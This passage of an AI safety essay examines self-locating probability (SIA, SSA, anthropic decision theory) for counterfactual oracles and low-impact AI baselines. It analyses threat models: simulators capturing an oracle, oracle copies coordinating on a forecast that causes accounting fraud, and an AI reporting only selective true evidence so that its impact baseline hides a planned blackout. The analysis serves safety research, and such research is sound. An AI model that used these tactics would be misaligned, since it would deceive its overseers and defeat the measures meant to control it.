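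A commenter called Ofer asked what makes "this box" special. If the oracle is an ordinary trained model, a distant superintelligence could have generated all its training data and its current question. A simulated oracle would receive the same instruction and find itself in what looked like the same box.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) works through a related case in detail. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is in the boxes.

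Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one, so Neal gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If you are real, taking only the opaque box costs you $1,000. If you are simulated, taking only that box makes the predictor put $1 million in it for the real you. The average gain is $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. By the same calculation, it recommends this whenever the chance that you are simulated is more than 1 in 1,001.

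This result requires the simulated chooser to care what happens to the real one. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for it not to care, since the two have almost the same thoughts and neither knows which one it is. In an earlier version of the argument, Neal added that both might want the money to go to the same charity. But a simulated chooser who cares only about its own fate gains nothing either way, so it should choose as if it were real and take both boxes.

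Neal's condition also limits Armstrong's warning. A counterfactual oracle earns a score only when its own answer is hidden, so an answer that people read can raise another oracle's score but never its own. If the oracle cares only about its own score, it has no causal reason to help the others, even if it doesn't know which oracle it is. It has such a reason only if it values every copy's score, as it might if training gave it the goal "make this program score well".

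An oracle that cared only about its own score would still be vulnerable to anthropic capture. Neal's predictor doesn't reward the simulated chooser, but the simulators in our example score each simulated oracle inside its simulation. The more an oracle cares about its own score, the more influence the simulators have over it.

Neal is cautious about applying the analysis to AI. Engineers could duplicate a digital chooser perfectly, which is probably impossible for a person, but it isn't clear whether two computers running the same AI in identical surroundings would contain two conscious beings or one. If there were only one, the probability of 1/2 would be hard to justify. Copies also shouldn't always think of themselves as one person making one choice. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, each chooser does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98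 percent. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because occasionally the real chooser takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

### Giving simulated worlds a prior of zero

Armstrong's answer to Ofer was to give the oracle a prior of zero for worlds in which another AI simulates it. This would defeat the attack under every principle in the table, because zero multiplied by any number of copies is still zero. A very small prior would be less safe. Under SIA, a prior of one in a billion would give a million copies a weight of only 0.001, but a trillion copies a weight of 1,000.

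Armstrong conceded that his answer fails against a superintelligence that could simulate the whole reachable universe, because the oracle could not distinguish that simulation from reality by its size or detail. He thought the answer would work against most others.

Ofer replied that designers would have to build this prior into the oracle from the start. Designers choose a model's training data and method, but they don't directly set its prior. Telling a finished model to ignore simulations would not be enough, because simulators could include the same instruction and still give the best score to the answer they wanted. This seems right for a system that tries to maximize its score.

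It seems less convincing for a system that tries to answer the question as its users meant it. Suppose they ask about the company on Earth and tell the oracle to behave as if it were the real one. An oracle that does this will answer 6 even if it assigns a 99.9 percent probability to being simulated, because 6 is the right answer about the real company. It will score terribly in the simulations, where its answer is wrong by 44, but it doesn't need a prior of zero on being simulated. Designers would, however, have to train a system to answer the intended question even when another answer would score better, which is the difficulty that Wei Dai raised about oracles that tamper with their records.

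Real erasures offer some protection against simulators who interfere all the time. If an oracle answers 49.96 and the real profit is 6, the large error is evidence against simulators controlling its results, and training will push its later answers back towards 6. To keep their influence, simulators would have to reproduce ordinary results faithfully and interfere only when an important question came up. An oracle that expected this would forecast accurately on every routine question, so its record would not reveal the problem. The danger is greatest for rare and urgent questions, such as whether to go to war, whose answers operators are least willing to erase.

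## Whether designers can settle or avoid the choice of principle

Changing the principle moved the baseline in the blackout example from 0.108 to 0.828 and affected how far simulators could steer an oracle, so designers would like to know which principle is correct. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that in many cases no answer is more rational than another. If so, designers must either pick an answer or find a way to do without one.

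### Whether a correct principle exists

Suppose you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is. You're unsure only because you don't know an ordinary fact, which is how long a certain person slept. Adlam calls this *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. Self-locating uncertainty is *pure* if all the possibilities belong to the same world. For example, Dr. Evil can know that the world contains both him and his duplicate without knowing which of them he is, and no physical process placed him in one body instead of the other.

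An oracle can be uncertain both about the outcome of a chance event and about which instance it is. A random draw determines whether anyone reads its answer, and engineers can test the draw by counting its outcomes. No comparable process determines which of 1,000 identical instances the oracle is.

In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam first considers whether practical goals could favour one way of assigning pure self-locating probabilities. In one example, you fall asleep and seven duplicates replace you, each with a different hair colour. On waking, each duplicate bets on her own hair colour before she sees it. They think alike, so they all place the same bet, and none can favour herself. If they want the highest total winnings, they should bet as if each colour had a probability of 1/7. But if the red-haired duplicate will die too soon to spend anything, they might ignore her winnings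 and bet as if red had a probability of zero and every other colour 1/6.

In general, if the winnings of duplicate *i* count with weight *c*<sub>i</sub>, the duplicates should bet as if the probability of being duplicate *i* were *c*<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all the weights. The goal alone determines these odds, and no experiment could add anything. With a die, wanting to win as much as possible doesn't tell you the odds, so you have to examine the die or roll it. Adlam concludes that the duplicates' probabilities only reflect how much you care about each duplicate, which isn't settled by rationality.

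Perhaps the aim of believing what is true favours equal probabilities, as Elga's principle of indifference requires. Adlam replies with Bertrand's paradox: indifference gives different answers depending on how you divide the possibilities. You could give each face of a die 1/6, or "one" and "not one" 1/2 each. With a die, you can choose between these divisions by looking at how it is made and thrown. But no comparable process makes you one duplicate rather than another, so you can't use one to decide whether to divide the possibilities by person or, say, by kilogram of body weight. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, make the same point with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. That 43 percent isn't the probability of anything until somebody picks a marble.

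If this is right, an oracle could give its simulated copies no weight without making a mistake, and simulators could not steer such an oracle by running more copies.

### What known chances rule out

Builes defends equal probabilities in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Suppose you and an exact duplicate are in two identical rooms, and the person in room 2 will soon be tortured. If you are more confident of being in room 1, so is your duplicate. Each of you then thinks you are probably safe and the other probably isn't, although you both have the same evidence. Adlam replies that this disagreement is a fault only if there is a single rational answer, which is the point in dispute.

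A stronger reply is that uneven weights can conflict with known chances. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore this while asking whether people may assume that they are not deceived. In their example, one person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies. Someone then tosses a fair coin to decide which room a new person will appear in on Tuesday. On tails, the room is green. On heads, it is white but lit with green light, so the new person is deceived about its colour. Suppose you give deceived people a tenth of the weight of others. Under SSA, each world keeps its probability of 1/2, which you divide among the people in it in proportion to their weights. The Monday person gets 10/11 of that half in the heads world and half of it in the tails world. If you then learn that it is Monday, your probability for heads is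 20/31, or about 65 percent, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

So the weights affect predictions about ordinary events, which experiments can test. But equal weights don't remove the problem, since SSA already made Beauty favour heads after learning that it was Monday. Under SIA, uneven weights leave the probability of heads at 1/2 but cause a different problem. Suppose you know that you will see a red wall when you open your eyes, with a 1 percent chance that trick lighting will be the reason. If you give deceived people the same reduced weight as before, your probability for the trick drops to about 0.1 percent once you look, even though you saw what you expected. An AI that reasoned this way would become less suspicious that a camera feed was doctored just by watching it.

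Adlam mostly sets aside mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty, which involve both ordinary and pure uncertainty, but thinks Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday. This view also has a drawback, because her belief after learning the day can differ from the one she previously thought the news would support. Suppose she initially assigns a share *s* of her probability for tails to Monday. Her initial probability for heads given Monday is then 1/(1 + *s*), which is above the 1/2 she gives heads after learning that it is Monday, unless she was already certain that it wasn't Tuesday.

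Dogramaci and colleagues don't settle which of these drawbacks to accept. They show that pure self-locating probabilities are more constrained than Adlam suggests once combined with known chances, but they don't identify a principle that designers could install.

Even Elga's principle of indifference would not be enough. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that the principle does not determine how to weigh Beauty's tails wakings against the heads waking. The blackout baseline depends on a similar comparison, between a world with one instance and a world with 1,000.

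Adlam recommends assigning probabilities to worlds first and dividing them among observers afterwards. One of Adlam's suggested methods updates the same way as FNC, so the blackout baseline would still depend on whether the instances have identical evidence.

### Letting the score decide

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, ask which answer would make Beauty's beliefs most accurate. They measure error by the squared difference between her probability for heads, *p*, and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She has one belief to score on heads and two on tails. If she adds up the errors, the expected total is

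½(1 − *p*)² + ½ × 2*p*²

which is lowest when *p* is 1/3. If she averages the errors within each outcome, the 2 disappears and the best answer is 1/2. An answer of 1/3 has an expected total error of 1/3, compared with 3/8 for an answer of 1/2. The expected average errors are 5/18 and 1/4, so the order reverses.

Kierland and Monton think Beauty, whose wakings all belong to one person, can reasonably aim to minimise either the total or the average inaccuracy of her beliefs. For duplicates they favour the average, because they think you should not make your own beliefs less accurate to reduce other people's errors. They also worry that minimising the total can make very improbable ideas seem likely. Suppose you give a probability of one in a billion billion to the idea that the world splits into a billion copies every second. By the reasoning behind the 1/3 answer, that idea becomes as likely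 as not after two seconds.

Developers training an oracle on hidden answers have to make the same choice. In an invented version of the blackout example, the oracle answers the question in many training rounds, each with a different maker. In 99 of every 100 rounds, the maker is a small laboratory with one instance. In the remaining round, it is a company with 1,000 instances, which all read the same text and give the same answer. One random draw per round hides either all the answers or none.

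If training adds up the squared errors of every hidden answer, each company round counts 1,000 times as much as a laboratory round, and the best answer is 0.828. If training averages the errors within each draw, every round counts equally, and the best answer is 0.108. Both figures describe the data correctly, since a blackout follows 82.8 percent of the hidden answers but only 10.8 percent of the rounds. SIA gives the first figure and the unadjusted ur-prior gives the second, but the developers can train for either without deciding which principle is true.

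Adding makes sense if each answer goes to a different customer and the developers want as many customers as possible to get a good forecast. A baseline describes one town's winter, so counting each winter once makes more sense. That requires a single draw to cover all the instances. If every instance has its own draw, a company round contains 1,000 draws, and averaging per draw gives 0.828 again.

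Developers could also make this choice by accident. An Alignment Forum post called *Sleeping Beauty* describes a third way to score repeated experiments, which is to average over all the wakings in all of them. Beauty's best answer is then 1/2 with one experiment, 5/12 with two, and close to 1/3 with many. Training software often does something similar by averaging the error over all the answers in a batch. In the blackout example, the oracle's best answer would then depend on the batch size. It would be 0.108 with one round per batch, about 0.57 with 100 rounds, and close to 0.828 with many thousands.

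None of this helps with a low-impact AI whose baseline is a world where nobody switched it on. The AI gives no answers in that world, so its total error there is zero whatever it believes, and its average error is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Training can still affect how the AI estimates that baseline, but there are no answers from that world to show whether the estimate was right.

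### One policy for every copy

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* does not use self-locating probabilities. An agent using it chooses the policy that would best serve its values if every copy whose decisions are linked to its own also followed that policy. The agent gives each world the probability an outside observer would, without updating on its own existence.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to pay £*x*, she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. If she values the total, the policy is worth

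½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she values the average over her wakings, the policy is worth ½ − *x*, and she should pay no more than £1/2. These are the bets people would expect from someone who gives tails 2/3 under SIA or 1/2 under SSA, but she has used only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that, in problems where the payouts add up, a causal decision theorist who gives heads a probability of 1/3 always maximises her overall expected payout, while one who gives it 1/2 sometimes doesn't. This supports 1/3, and so SIA, only for someone who wants the largest total payout.

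Anthropic decision theory moves the disagreement from beliefs to values, and the old difficulties remain. If Beauty averages over other people as well as her own copies, her top price rises from £1/2 to £4/7 with one other person and to almost £2/3 with 1,000. Armstrong notes that this closely matches the effect of a larger reference class under SSA. Telling her to be selfish doesn't settle her price either. If the coin creates one copy on heads and two on tails, a copy that cares only about its own body will pay up to £2/3, but one that also cares about whichever copy exists on heads will pay only £1/2.

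Still, it is better to treat the choice as one about values. Designers can't discover by experiment whether SIA is true, but they can decide whether to add or average, and give reasons that other people can examine. In an example from Kierland and Monton, Beauty and her duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to their error. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason to adopt 1/3, whatever the evidence supports.

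Some oversight decisions don't depend on the choice. For example, the earlier plan gained 0.5 points and made a blackout certain. Under the outsider's probabilities, its penalty of 0.892 leaves each instance 0.392 points worse off. The total loss is between 0.392 and 392 points, so the AI rejects the plan whether it goes by the average or the total. The choice matters if the result for each instance depends on the maker. Suppose each instance loses 0.1 points if the maker is the laboratory and gains 0.1 if it is the company. The expected average is then a loss of 0.098 points, but the expected total is a gain of 0.901.

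### When copies choose together

The theory is riskier for a counterfactual oracle, whose safety depends on it not caring what happens when people read its answer. Suppose two copies of an oracle forecast a company's profit, and each has a separate 1% chance that a random draw hides its answer. The profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability, and an honest forecast of 6 doesn't change it. But if anyone reads a forecast of 10, an executive will falsify the accounts to show a profit of exactly 10.

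If both copies answer 6, each has an expected score of −4 when its answer is hidden. If both answer 10, a copy whose answer is hidden has an expected score of −0.2. In 99 cases out of 100 the other copy's forecast is visible, so the profit is 10 and the hidden answer's error is zero. In the remaining case both answers are hidden, and the expected score is −20.

A causal oracle that expects the other copy to answer 6 also answers 6, since its own visible answer never earns it anything. An oracle using anthropic decision theory compares the two shared policies and chooses 10, causing the fraud. It chooses 10 whether it adds or averages the scores. It would still choose 10 if it counted only its own score, because both copies gain from the arrangement. Armstrong's theory also allows such cooperation between systems that aren't identical, as long as each would honour the arrangement if the other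 did. His default-output rule for oracles is meant to prevent such coordination.

Designers could give the oracle the outsider's probabilities without the shared policies. The oracle would then assign a fixed probability to each possible maker, but would still treat the other copies' answers as given.

### A baseline computed by someone else

The simplest remedy is to have a person or a separate system, rather than the AI, record a prior and use it to compute the baseline before the switch-on. The table uses the blackout example to compare this with the other remedies.

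| Remedy | Baseline | Covers an AI that never ran? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the errors of all hidden answers | 0.828 | No | Running more instances changes the answer |
| Average the errors within each shared draw | 0.108 | No | One draw must cover every instance |
| Choose one policy for all copies | Uses the outsider's 0.108 | Yes | Copies may cooperate against their users |
| Have an outsider use a fixed prior | 0.108 | Yes | Leaves out what only the AI knows |

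Unlike the AI, an outside Evaluator can also test her method by comparing her forecasts with what happened after failed launches or in towns where nobody ran an AI.

The Evaluator's baseline ignores anything the AI could infer about its maker from its own existence. This usually doesn't matter, because an Evaluator who works for the maker already knows who made the AI. She can set the baseline at 0.1 for the laboratory or 0.9 for the company, which is more accurate than the average that any principle would give. If she doesn't know the maker, she can treat how she came across the AI as ordinary evidence, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 machines.

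The more serious loss is the AI's knowledge of everything else. Suppose it studies the laboratory's grid and finds a worn transformer that makes a blackout 90 percent likely, whether or not the AI runs. If the Evaluator keeps her baseline at 0.1, the AI's measured impact is 0.8, although it did nothing to cause the blackout. Updating on public news solved the day-of-mourning case but would not help here, because only the AI has noticed the fault.

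She could let the AI tell her about the transformer, check it herself and raise her baseline to 0.9. But an AI that planned to cause a blackout could report the worn transformer and not mention the repair crew due next week. Everything it said would be true, but the higher baseline would hide most of the AI's impact. To prevent this, she would have to look for the missing evidence herself, so her baseline could only be as well informed as her own investigation.

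A person also couldn't estimate the millions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want the penalty to cover. She would need a separate predictor, which might run as many copies and treat its own existence as evidence. Telling it who made the AI would remove the uncertainty in the blackout example. Its designers would still need to give it a fixed prior for anything else that its existence might seem to reveal.
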